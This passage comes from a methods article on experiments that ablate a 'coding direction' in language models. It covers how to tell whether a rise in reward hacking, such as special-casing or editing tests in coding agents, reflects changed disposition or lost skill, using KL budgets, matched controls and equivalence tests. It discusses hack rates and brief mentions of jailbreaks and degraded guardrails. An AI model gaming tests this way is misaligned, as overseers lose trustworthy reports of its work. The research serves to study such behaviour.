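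A budget on the average KL per token is much looser. Suppose ablation changes one decision in a run of 2,000 tokens, raising the chance of a hack at that point from 5% to 30%. The KL at that token is 0.20, but the average over the run is only 0.0001. A model can therefore stay within budget despite a change in disposition that acts at a few decisions, or a loss of skill that causes a few fatal mistakes. A study should state whether its κ is per token or per run.

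The best compromise is to report κ on neutral and code prompts, but to use only the neutral value as a limit. The code value measures how much the ablation changed the model's coding, but does not limit that change. Perplexity on human-written code can serve as a second limit. A lasting rise means the model has become worse at predicting competent code. A greater willingness to special-case tests should have little effect on this perplexity, as long as the text contains few such special cases.

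Perplexity doesn't measure whether programs work. Judgements of style don't either, which is a problem even for directions that do relate to code. *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control* notes that stronger steering can degrade output quality, and that the AI judge it uses to identify the chosen language or library doesn't fully measure correctness.

### What these measures miss in long agent runs

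A 16-token comparison covers only the start of an answer, where some kinds of steering cause most of their change. *Steering Externalities* (2026) measured the KL token by token in two chat models steered towards compliance or JSON output, and found that it was largest in the first few tokens of the answer and then quickly levelled off. Those behaviours depend heavily on how an answer opens, but a coding agent may decide to edit a test only after tens of thousands of tokens. Some of the prompts for κ should therefore be excerpts from late in real coding runs.

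Both κ and perplexity also use prefixes that the ablated model didn't produce in a real run. At each position, the model only has to predict the next token of a competent text, whereas in a real run it has to continue from its own mistakes. If ablation adds a 0.1% chance of a serious mistake at each step, about 18% of 200-step runs will contain at least one.

Averages also hide rare mistakes. Suppose a program has 1,000 tokens, and ablation makes the right token ten times less likely at ten critical points. Perplexity rises by only 2.3%, but an error at any of those points could break the program.

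| Measure | What it detects | What it can miss in a long agent run |
|---|---|---|
| κ on neutral prompts | Damage to general language ability | Damage that appears only on code |
| κ on code prompts | Any change in how the model continues code | Whether the change is in skill or disposition, and changes later than the chosen excerpts |
| Perplexity on human-written code | Worse prediction of competent code | Rare fatal errors, misuse of tools, and failure to recover from mistakes |

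### How far benchmark budgets can be trusted

A benchmark budget limits how many points a model may lose on standard tests. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) tested how reliable such budgets are on four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, one each from the Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5 series. It used directions for seven behaviours: sycophancy, refusal, hallucination (making up facts), corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown), survival instinct, a preference for short-term reward, and coordination with other AI systems. Neither the directions nor the tests involved coding.

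For each model and behaviour, Raj computed a difference in means from paired answers and chose the layer where steering had the largest effect. He then tried four steering strengths in each direction. The budget covered three multiple-choice tests: MMLU for academic knowledge, ARC-Challenge for science, and HellaSwag for choosing the most plausible continuation of a text.

A dose met the budget only if the lower confidence bound on the change in accuracy was within the limit on all three tests. If accuracy falls by 1 point and the lower bound is a fall of 2.4 points, the dose meets a budget of 3 points but not one of 1 point. Under this rule, the experimenter must show that the damage is within the limit, so a dose can't pass merely because a small test with a wide confidence interval failed to detect the damage.

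Raj selected the dose that had the largest effect while meeting the budget, then tested it unchanged on new questions. An intervention passed if its effect on behaviour was still clearly above zero and it again met the budget on all three tests. There were 56 combinations of model, behaviour and steering direction.

| Budget | Combinations with a usable dose | Survived on new questions | Survival rate |
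|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

At the 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 behavioural effects persisted on new questions, but only 9 of the 24 interventions met the budget again. Results also varied by model, as four of Mistral's five interventions survived and none of Llama 2's three did.

Noise partly explains the low survival rate at 1 point, as Raj points out. Suppose steering flips 5% of the answers between correct and incorrect, equally often in each direction. With 1,500 questions, the standard error is about 0.6 points, which puts the lower bound about 1 point below the measured change. A harmless intervention would then fail a 1-point budget about half the time on a single test. Selection also lowers the survival rate, because a dose that barely met the budget may have been lucky on the first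 set of questions.

Capabilities outside the budget declined much more. At the doses selected for the 3-point budget, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.63% on average, and stronger interventions generally caused larger increases. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, fell by an average of 10.24 points. Raj used only 64 of these problems, so the drop was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 conditions.

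The arithmetic result could recur in coding experiments, since both kinds of problem require many correct steps in a row. If a solution takes eight steps and the chance of getting each one right falls from 98% to 96.5%, the chance of solving the problem falls from 85% to 75%. A multiple-choice test that needs only one such step would show a loss of 1.5 points.

Raj also had the models write free-form answers at these doses. In 12 of 288 sets of answers, at least one answer hadn't ended after 4,096 tokens. All 12 came from Llama 3.1 under steering that had met the 3-point budget. Loops like these make token counts an unreliable measure of effort.

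A budget for a coding ablation should therefore include a programming test, such as short problems with hidden tests. The experimenter should also check the final dose on problems that were not used to choose it.

Checking that output is fluent does not replace such a test. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) steered two Llama models towards 14 styles, such as humorous or professional, while the models answered 171 MMLU questions. They used Auto Steer, Goodfire's tool for finding directions from a written description. Accuracy fell from 64.1% to 46.3% in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 85.5% to 73.4% in the 70-billion-parameter one.

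An AI judge also rated how coherent each answer was. Across individual answers, the correlation between coherence and correctness was 0.302 in the smaller model and 0.307 in the larger one, so coherence accounts for about 9% of the variation in correctness. The least coherent answers were correct 30% to 35% of the time and the most coherent ones 70% to 90%, so a coherence check can catch a model that has broken down but will miss many wrong answers that read well. Sprejer and colleagues used one steering strength and no coding tasks, so the correlation may be different for code.

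Two more studies suggest that overlap between directions poorly predicts damage. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three models, and similarity between directions explained at most 23% of the side effects. Raj found a correlation of 0.29 between the cosine of two directions and the effect of steering one behaviour on the other. The correlation was only 0.04 when signs were ignored, so overlap barely predicted the size of a side effect.

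### Control directions matched on KL

A budget limits the damage but doesn't show that an effect depends on the coding direction, because any disturbance of the same size might make a model hack more. To test this, the experimenter repeats the intervention with control directions, adjusting the dose of each until its κ matches that of the coding direction.

Luo and colleagues compared their anti-sycophancy direction in Qwen3-14B with 960 controls, 320 from each of three families. Isotropic controls are completely random directions. PCA controls are random combinations of the eight directions along which the activations vary most. For the sign-randomized controls, they rebuilt the direction from the same example pairs after swapping the labels in a random subset of pairs. The original direction changed the score for the non-sycophantic answer by 4.23.

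| Control family | Standard deviation of cosine with the original | Share with a cosine of 0.5 or more | 95th percentile of effect | Controls with a larger effect than the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 0.014 | 0% | 2.35 | 0 of 320 |
| PCA | 0.338 | 7.8% | 3.84 | 0 of 320 |
| Sign-randomized | 0.577 | 25.3% | 4.12 | 4 of 320 |

Isotropic controls had an average effect of 1.12, or 26.5% of the original effect. So about a quarter of the effect at this budget didn't require any particular direction. If ablating a coding direction raised the hack rate by 12 points and matched random interventions raised it by 3, only the remaining 9 points would be evidence about the coding direction.

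The original direction clearly beat the isotropic and PCA controls on average effect, but it missed the preregistered threshold against the sign-randomized ones. The four controls that exceeded the original direction had cosine similarities of 0.80 to 0.93 with it, so they were nearly the same direction.

A control vector made by swapping labels at random often still points along the same line as the original direction. The swaps make the average difference much shorter, because positive and negative terms cancel, but the experimenter then scales the vector back up to match the KL. In the extreme case where every pair has the same difference d, any random combination of +d and −d that doesn't cancel exactly is a multiple of d. After rescaling, the control is then either identical to the original or exactly opposite to it.

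Luo and colleagues measure this with

A = rms(dᵢᵀu) / rms(‖dᵢ‖)

where dᵢ is the difference for pair i, u is the unit vector along the average difference, and rms is the root mean square. If half the pairs have the difference (3, 4) and half have (3, −4), the average is (3, 0), each difference has a component of 3 along it and a length of 5, and A is 0.6. This is approximately the standard deviation of the cosine between the shuffled and original directions. The number of pairs drops out of the formula, so collecting more examples doesn't solve the problem. For the direction in the table, A was 0.606 and the measured value was 0.577. Across 21 combinations of examples and layers in two related series of Qwen models, the simulated values ranged from 0.440 to 0.921.

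The problem is probably worse for coding directions. If each pair presents the same task in an agentic framing and a chat framing, the differences will be similar from pair to pair and A will be high. Ablation adds to the problem because ablating v and ablating −v have the same effect, so a control with a cosine of −0.9 is as close to the original as one with +0.9. In Luo and colleagues' data, about half of the sign-randomized controls have an absolute cosine of at least 0.5. Fully ablating a control with a cosine of 0.9 removes 81% of the average difference between the two sets of inputs. Experimenters who use shuffled controls should report A and the distribution of cosines, and should not conclude that a direction is irrelevant because it narrowly fails to beat the controls.

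A direction can beat random controls without being unique. Among all 960 controls, those with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to the original direction had 73% of its effect on average, and those with a similarity of about 0.7 had 91%. These averages mix control families that differ in other ways, but many directions near a coding direction might work almost as well.

Staying within the budget also doesn't prove that a direction is labeled correctly. Luo and colleagues tested their directions on pairs of prompts, with the user wrong in one and right in the other. Across two models and two scoring methods, steering raised the score for correcting a wrong user in all four cases. In three of them, it also lowered the score for the correct answer when the user was right, as if it had made the model contradict users in general. In a coding experiment, comparing results on the original and impossible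 versions of a programming problem can expose the same kind of labeling mistake.

Raj's controls gave more favourable results. At each of 109 settings, he compared the steering direction with 20 random directions of equal length, 20 label-shuffled directions and 20 random directions with matched KL. The average effect of each kind of control was close to zero. The steering direction's effect exceeded the 97.5th percentile of the equal-length controls at 96% of the settings, but exceeded that of the KL-matched controls at only 84% and that of the shuffled controls at only 72%.

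The near-zero averages don't necessarily contradict the 26.5% in Luo and colleagues' study. Raj counted steering in either direction as a gain when the behaviour moved the intended way. A disturbance that always raises a score would therefore count as a gain in one direction and a loss in the other, and the two would largely cancel in the average.

Matching KL takes an extra step for ablation. Because ablating a random direction removes so little, there may be no reasonable λ that makes it as disruptive as the coding ablation. A fairer control moves the activation along a random direction w in proportion to its excess along the coding direction:

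h′ = h − m(vᵀh − c)w

This leaves the coding component in place because w is orthogonal to v. The shift is large on code and small elsewhere, as in the real ablation. The experimenter adjusts m until κ on code prompts matches the real ablation's, since κ on neutral prompts may be close to zero for both.

The number of controls limits how strong the evidence can be. With B controls, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), or 0.048 for 20 controls, reached when none of them beats the coding direction. Luo and colleagues found that 100 controls per family were too few to compare with three families at the 1% level, and used 320. That many is impractical for long agent tasks, because with 60 three-hour runs per control, 320 controls would take 57,600 processor-hours. It makes more sense to test many controls on short problems and only a few in full runs.

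### A random direction can be inert for one behaviour and not another

*From Behavior to Mechanism* tested a direction in Llama 3.3 70B that controls whether the model asks a clarifying question instead of answering. The study split 100 prompts into halves, found the direction on one half and tested it on the other, then swapped the halves. Ablating this direction reduced the number of clarifying questions from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one test and from 23 to 5 in the other. Ablating a random direction barely changed these counts, which were 19 and 23, although it changed the text of 42 and 44 of the 50 responses.

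Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) got a different result in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* when they steered stories written by OLMo-3.1-32B. They added a direction that predicts whether the next event in a story will be social, meaning it changes relationships between characters. At the two highest strengths, this raised the share of social events by 17.1 and 26.1 percentage points, while a random orthogonal direction of the same length lowered it by 6.6 and 7.8 points.

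The random direction caused almost no visible damage. Of those 200 stories, the AI annotator flagged one for disruptive repetition and none for degenerating into nonsense. A researcher who checked only text quality would have concluded that the random direction had no effect.

The two studies used different models and behaviours, and one ablated directions while the other added them. Jung and colleagues also tested only one random direction, which may have been unusual. Even so, a control that leaves the hack rate unchanged could still affect how long a model works or whether it follows instructions, so an experimenter has to run the controls on every behaviour under study. Two interventions with the same κ can also damage programming skill by different amounts, so the experimenter has to measure that damage and include controls matched to the coding ablation on coding competence.

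## Comparing models at equal coding competence

Two interventions with the same κ disturb a model's predictions equally, but a program depends on some predictions far more than on others. Suppose the intact model picks between two equally good variable names at ten tokens in a program, with 50% probability each, and predicts the correct operator with 99% probability at ten other tokens. One intervention changes the probabilities for each pair of names to 80% and 20%. Another lowers the probability of each correct operator to 76.5%. Both produce a KL of about 0.22 at each of the ten tokens they affect. The program still works after the first intervention, but the second cuts the chance that all ten operators are right from 90% to 7%.

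Removing equal amounts of the network doesn't equalize skill. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper, zeroing the five attention heads most important for arithmetic word problems lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on them by about 41%, while zeroing five random heads lowered it by 6%. Zeroing the random heads also lowered scores on two programming benchmarks by only 1% and 3%.

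To separate lost skill from a changed disposition, the experimenter needs a capability-matched control, which is a model that programs as badly as the ablated one but still has the coding direction. If the ablated model hacks more than the control, lost skill can't easily explain the difference.

A brain-imaging study shows why comparing an ablated model only with the intact one isn't enough. In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) zeroed 1% of the parameters that matter across languages. The correlation between listeners' brain activity and the predictions made from the models' activations then fell by 60%. But perplexity in Qwen2.5-7B also rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. A model that can no longer predict text would probably do worse at predicting brain activity whatever those parameters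 represented.

### Building the control

The experimenter first measures the share of calibration tasks that the ablated model solves honestly, then creates a control by damaging a copy of the original model in some other way until it solves the same share. The calibration tasks should offer no shortcuts. If the ablated model cheated on tasks it could have solved, its honest solve rate would understate its coding ability, and a control matched to that rate would be too weak.

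In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) tuned interventions to a performance level in this way, though not with coding directions. They asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain everyday and technical topics while steering it towards an unrelated subject. For each direction, they chose the strength at which an AI judge gave the model's first attempt an average score of 30 out of 100. With this tuning, the model stopped and restarted its answer in 7.4% of responses. In a separate sweep that used the same strength for every direction, the rate peaked at 2.7%, because the shared strength was too high for some directions and too low for others.

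They then zeroed 26 internal features associated with self-correction. The restart rate fell to 5.5%, while the average first-attempt score barely changed, from 26.3 to 27.4. Zeroing random features didn't reduce restarts. This pattern, in which the model is equally competent but less inclined to try again, is the one to look for after a coding ablation.

Random noise is the easiest kind of damage to tune. To leave the coding direction alone at the layer where the noise enters, the experimenter removes the noise's component along it:

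h′ = h + s(ε − v vᵀε)

Here ε is a random vector and s sets the strength. Later layers can still change the component along v, so the experimenter has to check that this component continues to separate coding inputs from others.

*Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) suggests that adding noise to units also gives more reproducible results than deleting them. The standard deviation across different choices of units was 5.3% of the mean with noise and 23.6% when the units were set to zero.

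But noise can also change a model's disposition. Shahani and Scheutz (2025), in *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, found that noise in the activations raised the rate of harmful outputs by up to 27% while leaving step-by-step reasoning largely intact. If noise also makes a model more willing to cheat, the control will hack more than its loss of skill would explain, and the experimenter will attribute too much of the ablated model's hacking to lost skill. Models can also recognize such noise, according to *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026), and might behave differently when they do.

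Ablating an unrelated direction resembles the coding ablation more closely, but removing a single random direction usually does too little damage. The experimenter can remove many directions at once or use the control from the last section that shifts activations along a random direction in proportion to their coding component. That control would now be tuned to match the solve rate instead of κ. An unrelated direction may also have its own effect on behavior, as the random direction did in Jung and colleagues' story experiment.

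### Quantized models, checkpoints and siblings

Quantization rounds a model's weights so they can be stored with fewer bits. It is a convenient way to damage a model because tools for it already exist, but the usual 4-bit versions may preserve too much coding ability to serve as controls. *Beyond Accuracy* (Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding models on 115 competition problems with two methods of 4-bit quantization. None of the eight comparisons showed a statistically significant loss of accuracy after correction for multiple tests. The largest drop was from 13.9% to 10.7%.

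Quantization changed how the models worked more than it changed their accuracy. Over three runs of each problem, the smallest model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, solved 17 without running any code and 10 after running some before it was quantized. Under one quantization method, these counts became 0 and 25. Devstral tried to run code on 42.0% of problems before quantization and on 21.4% after. A quantized control could therefore give a misleading baseline if the experimenter measures effort by how often a model tests its program.

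Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found that the effect of 4-bit quantization on refusal depends on the exact rounding errors. When Kaya supplied the first words of a compliant answer, 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content 6.2 percentage points more often than the original model. Without such a start, 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B complied with jailbreak prompts (prompts designed to get around refusals) 10.3 points less often than its original. Kaya also shuffled the rounding errors within small groups of weights, or replaced them with random errors of the same size. These altered errors had an average effect close to zero in both models, although individual versions changed Llama's compliance rate by as much as 7 points in either direction.

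Kaya's method also allows finer control over damage than bit widths, which offer only a few levels. If W is a weight matrix and E its rounding error, then W + aE applies any multiple a of that error, so an experimenter can adjust a until the solve rates match. Setting a = −1 reverses the sign of the error. In Llama, the reversed error raised compliance by an estimated 3.7 points, whereas the real error lowered it by 10.3.

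Averaging a control with its mirror image can also remove part of the control's bias. Suppose an error of size a changes the hack rate by about sa + qa². Averaging the changes for a and −a cancels sa, the term that depends on the particular error, and leaves qa². In Kaya's Llama experiment, this average is −3.3 points, a third of the original shift. Both versions would still need to match the ablated model's coding competence, and they may not.

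An earlier training checkpoint or a smaller model from the same series has the advantage of not being artificially damaged. But its disposition may differ, especially if the original model learned to hack late in training. *Countdown-Code* therefore measures hacking separately in the base model, after training on examples and after reinforcement learning. On a set of harder problems, 14% of the programs that passed the visible tests were hacks when Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote them after reinforcement learning. A checkpoint from before reinforcement learning could be as weak at programming as the ablated model but hack too little because it hadn't yet learned to. Using it as the control would make the ablation seem to have changed the model's disposition more than it did.

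It is best to use two controls with different likely biases, such as noise and an earlier checkpoint. If both hack at about the same rate, that rate is probably not due to a side effect specific to one of them. If their rates differ, the gap gives some idea of how much the conclusion depends on the choice of control.

### Matching on new tasks and at each difficulty level

An experimenter who tries ten noise strengths on the same 50 tasks will probably find one that matches the target solve rate partly by luck. At a true rate of 50%, the standard error on 50 tasks is 7 points. The solve rates therefore have to match on tasks that weren't used to choose the strength. In Raj's study, effects on behavior carried over to new questions much better than limits on capability loss did, so the competence match is probably the less stable part of this comparison too.

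The scoring rule must also be identical for both models. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, reports that changing only the program that extracts final answers raised one model's measured accuracy from 23.2% to 56.6% on the same outputs.

Equal averages can hide large differences. Singh compared compressed models with their originals on 1,707 combinations of model and test. In 145 of these, the two versions had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of the 145 they got different questions right. This matters for hacking if the two models fail at different levels of difficulty, as in this invented example with equal numbers of easy, medium and hard tasks:

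| Difficulty | Chance of hacking after failing | Ablated model solves | Control solves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10% | 90% | 60% |
| Medium | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| Hard | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Average solve rate | | 50% | 50% |
| Resulting hack rate | | 20.3% | 16.3% |

Both models solve half the tasks and react to failure in the same way at every difficulty level, yet the ablated model hacks 4 percentage points more often because more of its failures are on hard tasks. Matching the models' solve rates within each difficulty level would remove this difference.

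The difficulty levels should come from the original model's results before the ablation, or from a property of the task such as its number of steps. In Thaman's benchmark, hacking stayed low on chains of one or two linked tasks, rose moderately up to four, and rose sharply at five, so grouping four-step and five-step chains together could leave a large mismatch between the tasks being compared.

Both models also need access to the same shortcuts. When Thaman tightened file access and protected the grading system, the hack rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate stayed at about 83%. A control tested in a slightly better-protected environment would therefore appear more honest at the same level of skill.

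### A worked example with 200 tasks

Suppose an experimenter runs the original model, the ablated model and a matched control once each on 200 tasks. These numbers are invented:

| Model | Honest solves | Hacks | Honest failures | Hacks per task not solved honestly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 160 (80%) | 12 (6%) | 28 (14%) | 30% |
| Ablated | 100 (50%) | 45 (22.5%) | 55 (27.5%) | 45% |
| Matched control | 100 (50%) | 30 (15%) | 70 (35%) | 30% |

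The ablation raised the hack rate by 16.5 percentage points. The control, which lost the same amount of competence but kept its coding direction, had a hack rate 9 points higher than the original's. If the control differs from the original only in competence, lost competence accounts for those 9 points, and the remaining 7.5 are the estimated effect of a changed disposition.

The 95% interval for that remainder is

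0.075 ± 1.96 × √(0.225 × 0.775/200 + 0.15 × 0.85/200) = 0.075 ± 0.076

or about −0.1 to 15.1 points. The data are compatible with no change of disposition and with one that adds 15 points, so 200 tasks don't settle the question. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 7.5 points, the experimenter would need about 420 tasks per model.

This calculation treats the two sets of results as independent, but both models attempted the same tasks. If both models hacked 20 of the tasks, then the ablated model alone hacked 25 others and the control alone hacked 10. A paired analysis uses just these 35 disagreements and gives an interval of about 1.8 to 13.2 points. The experimenter has to choose the paired analysis before seeing which interval excludes zero.

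Running 200 tasks once is more informative than running 100 tasks twice, because results on the same task tend to agree. In Mehboob and colleagues' study, the largest drop in accuracy had a p-value of 0.027 when they counted all 345 runs separately and 0.051 when they treated each of the 115 problems as one unit.

The match is also uncertain. Each model solved 100 of 200 tasks, so if we again treat the results as independent, the true solve rates could differ by about 10 points in either direction. If the control's true solve rate were 10 points higher than the ablated model's, and both hacked 30% of the tasks they couldn't solve, this mismatch alone would produce 3 of the 7.5 points. It would therefore help to use more tasks for matching the models, as well as more for measuring hacks.

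Suppose a second control, made by another method, also solves 50% of the tasks but hacks 20% of them. The estimated change in disposition would then be only 2.5 points. The experimenter should report both estimates, because the two controls have equal solve rates and those rates can't show which control is better.

### Comparing only tasks that both models solve

A simpler approach, which needs no control, is to compare the original and ablated models only on tasks that both solve. This comparison requires new runs, because the runs used to select the tasks ended in honest solutions and so can't also be hacks.

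Even with new runs, luck can distort which tasks are selected. Suppose the original model almost always solves 200 tasks, while the ablated model solves 100 of them 90% of the time and the other 100 only 30% of the time. After one run each, both models have solved about 120 tasks, including 30 that the ablated model usually fails. On the next run, the ablated model fails about 30 of the 120. If it hacks in 30% of its failures, its hack rate is 7.5% on tasks that it supposedly can solve. Requiring eight successes in ten runs would exclude nearly all of the harder tasks and lower the rate to about 3%.

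The main flaw is that the ablation determines which tasks remain in the comparison, and more runs don't fix this. A stronger ablation leaves an easier set, so results at different doses come from different tasks. The comparison also leaves out every task on which the ablated model gets stuck, where cheating would help it most.

The bias is worse if the experimenter selects tasks separately for each model. Medical statisticians know this problem from trials in which some patients die before doctors can measure their quality of life. Rubin (2006), in *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*, gives an invented trial with four kinds of patient:

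| Share of patients | Survive with the drug? | Survive without it? | Quality of life with the drug | Quality of life without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Yes | Yes | 900 | 700 |
| 40% | Yes | No | 600 | – |
| 20% | No | Yes | – | 800 |
| 20% | No | No | – | – |

Among survivors who took the drug, a third have a quality-of-life score of 900 and two thirds have 600, for an average of 700. Survivors who didn't take it average 750. The drug seems to lower quality of life by 50 points, although it raises the score by 200 for the only patients who survive either way. The comparison is misleading because the two groups of survivors contain different kinds of people.

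Rubin's solution, principal stratification, groups patients by what would happen to them under both treatments, not by what did happen. As the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains, the treatment can't change which group a patient belongs to, so comparisons within a group are fair. For the 200 tasks, assuming that the ablation never makes an unsolvable task solvable, the groups would be:

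| Original can solve it | Ablated model can solve it | Tasks | What a difference in hacking reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 100 | Willingness to cheat when an honest solution is within reach |
| Yes | No | 60 | Lost skill and disposition together |
| No | No | 40 | Willingness to cheat when stuck |
| No | Yes | 0 | Gained skill and disposition together |

Hacking, unlike quality of life, is defined even when the model can't solve the task, so the 40 tasks that neither model can solve are useful too. However, 40 tasks are too few for a precise comparison. If the original model hacks 30% of them and the ablated model 45%, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −6 to 36 points. The ablated model may also be further from a solution on these tasks and so make more failed attempts.

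In a medical trial, nobody can see how a patient would have fared under the other treatment. *Identification multiplicity across study designs* (2026) points out that randomization shows how many patients survive under each treatment but not how many would survive under both, so researchers have to add assumptions, which may be wrong. A common one is that the treatment never kills anyone who would otherwise live. Under this assumption, the data in Rubin's example imply an effect between −150 and 0, which excludes the true value of +200. The corresponding assumption for ablation, that it never helps the model solve a task, is also doubtful, because interventions on a model usually fix a few programs while breaking others.

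Language models make the problem easier because an experimenter can run both versions on every task many times to estimate which tasks each can solve. The estimate is imprecise for tasks near the limit of a version's ability. Even a task that a model solves in all ten of its runs could have a true success rate as low as 74%.

Sampling the original model repeatedly before the intervention is a useful safeguard, because it lets the experimenter group tasks in a way the ablation can't influence. The experimenter runs the original model perhaps 20 times on each task, groups the tasks by solve rate, and compares hacking within each group after the ablation. In Rubin's example, a measurement of quality of life taken before the trial separates the four kinds of patient perfectly and recovers the true effect of +200. The original model's solve rate won't be nearly as informative, because an ablation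 may remove the model's ability to solve one task but not another that was equally easy before. Grouping tasks in advance can therefore supplement a matched control but not replace it.

### Estimating ability and propensity together

The ability curve in the first section comes from item response theory, a branch of psychological testing that also offers a more systematic way to match by difficulty. It estimates each test-taker's ability θ and each task's difficulty b by fitting the curve σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

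With a = 1, if ablation lowers the solve rate on a task from 80% to 50%, then θ − b has fallen from 1.39 to 0, so the model has lost 1.39 units of ability. According to the curve, the same loss should lower the solve rate on other tasks from 95% to 83%, or from 50% to 20%. If the losses don't follow this pattern, the ablation has damaged some coding skills more than others, and a control with the same θ isn't a full match.

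To fit the curve, the experimenter can treat the original model, each ablation dose and each control as a separate test-taker. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) does this for planning tasks, treating each pairing of a model and a test condition as one test-taker. The scale of θ has no natural zero or unit, so the experimenter has to set both, for example by giving the original model an ability of zero and one reference task a slope of 1.

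*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) lists further conditions. The tasks must measure the assumed number of abilities, success on one task must not depend on success on another once ability is accounted for, the curves must fit the data, and the tasks must behave the same way for all groups of test-takers. Ablation could easily violate the last condition, for example by making string-handling tasks harder relative to the rest. An experimenter can check this by estimating task difficulties separately for the original and ablated models and comparing the estimates.

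*Position* (2025) distinguishes equal accuracy from equal ability. With the curve above, the estimate of ability θ depends on the sum of the slopes a of the solved tasks. A success on a task with a = 2 counts twice as much as one with a = 1, so two models that each solve 100 tasks can receive different ability estimates. The experimenter should decide in advance whether the control has to match accuracy or estimated ability.

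For a propensity φ with a lower limit b_l and an upper limit b_u, the full form of Romero-Alvarado and colleagues' two-sided curve is

P(success) = A · σ(a′(φ − b_l)) · σ(a′(b_u − φ))

with r = (b_u − b_l)/2, a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1 and A = 1/σ(a′r)². The factor A makes the probability exactly 1 at the middle of the interval. The adjusted slope a′ makes the curve steeper for narrow intervals, which keeps the probability near 50% at the limits. With a = 1 and limits of −2 and 4, success is certain at φ = 1, has a probability of 52% at φ = −2 and drops to 20% at φ = −3. If the upper limit goes to infinity, the ordinary ability curve remains.

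They tested this on 12 models and four propensities: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, introversion, and answering beyond one's knowledge. The questions were easy, so that a lack of ability wouldn't cause many failures. System prompts told each model to show the propensity at one of seven levels, from −3 to +3. The estimated propensity followed the prompted level closely, with a correlation of at least 0.90 in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity, but some models hardly responded to prompts about introversion. One estimate for OpenAI's o1 was −13.68 with an uncertainty of 393, so the data couldn't determine it.

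The researchers also tested whether propensities help predict which questions a model will answer correctly. They trained classifiers on ratings of how much each question demands of 18 capabilities, then added propensity ratings. On six existing benchmarks, this raised the area under the ROC curve by 0.019 when the classifier faced a benchmark it hadn't trained on, and by a statistically insignificant 0.0015 otherwise. So propensities add some information beyond capabilities, though little on these tests. The experiments changed propensities with prompts rather than by ablation, and didn't involve programming.

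An ablation study could combine the two curves by multiplying them:

P(honest solve) = (ability curve at θ) × (propensity curve at φ)

A single set of tasks can't separate ability from propensity. If the honest solve rate falls from 80% to 50%, ability may have fallen by 1.39 units, or the propensity factor may have fallen from 1 to 0.625. The experimenter needs some tasks on which only ability matters, such as problems with no shortcut and little need for persistence, and others so easy that only propensity matters. The experimenter could then test the model by using the estimates from these tasks to predict results on ordinary ones.

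The propensity tasks would also need new intervals, because the 28 propensities in the battery by Romero and colleagues do not include special-casing. The closest are probably conscientiousness and the need for achievement. A two-sided curve suits special-casing, since a function may have to treat one input differently, such as zero in a division, and a model that never did so would fail. But setting the intervals is difficult. When an AI rater judged the battery's questions without seeing the intended intervals, it matched both limits exactly for 30.5% of them and came within one level at both ends for 83.2%.

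### Claims of no change

Many conclusions in these studies are claims that two things are equal, for example that the control is as competent as the ablated model, or that ablation left the hack rate on easy problems unchanged. Failing to find a significant difference doesn't support such a claim, because a small enough experiment will rarely detect a difference even if there is one. The largest accuracy drop in Mehboob and colleagues' study wasn't significant after correction, but if real, it would mean the model lost almost a quarter of the problems it had solved.

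An equivalence test requires evidence for the claim of equality. The experimenter first chooses a margin m, the largest difference that would be unimportant. Two one-sided tests then check whether the data rule out a difference above m and one below −m. At the usual 5% level, this is equivalent to checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −m and m.

Kaya used an equivalence margin of 5 percentage points. When Kaya supplied the start of the answer, 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B produced harmful content exactly as often as the original, according to an AI judge. The 90% interval for the difference ran from −3.0 to 3.0 points, which is within the margin and so is evidence of equivalence. A smaller set of human labels gave an estimated difference of 0.7 points, but the interval, from −9.1 to 10.7, was too wide to establish equivalence.

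A difference can be statistically detectable and still lie within the margin. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, used a margin of 10 points to test whether models did equally well in both languages. All 12 models passed, although four showed a detectable difference of up to 4.8 points. That margin would be too wide for hacking rates. If the original model hacks in 6% of runs, the rate could more than double and still lie within the margin.

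The number of tasks required depends on how often the two models disagree. For an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence when there is truly no difference, Singh gives

n = 6.18 × d / m²

where d is the share of tasks on which one model succeeds and the other fails, or one hacks and the other doesn't. If the models disagree about hacking on 17.5% of tasks, as in the paired version of the 200-task example, a margin of 5 points requires about 430 tasks and a margin of 2 points about 2,700. Singh's tables of typical disagreement rates don't cover programming benchmarks, so an experimenter has to estimate d in a pilot.

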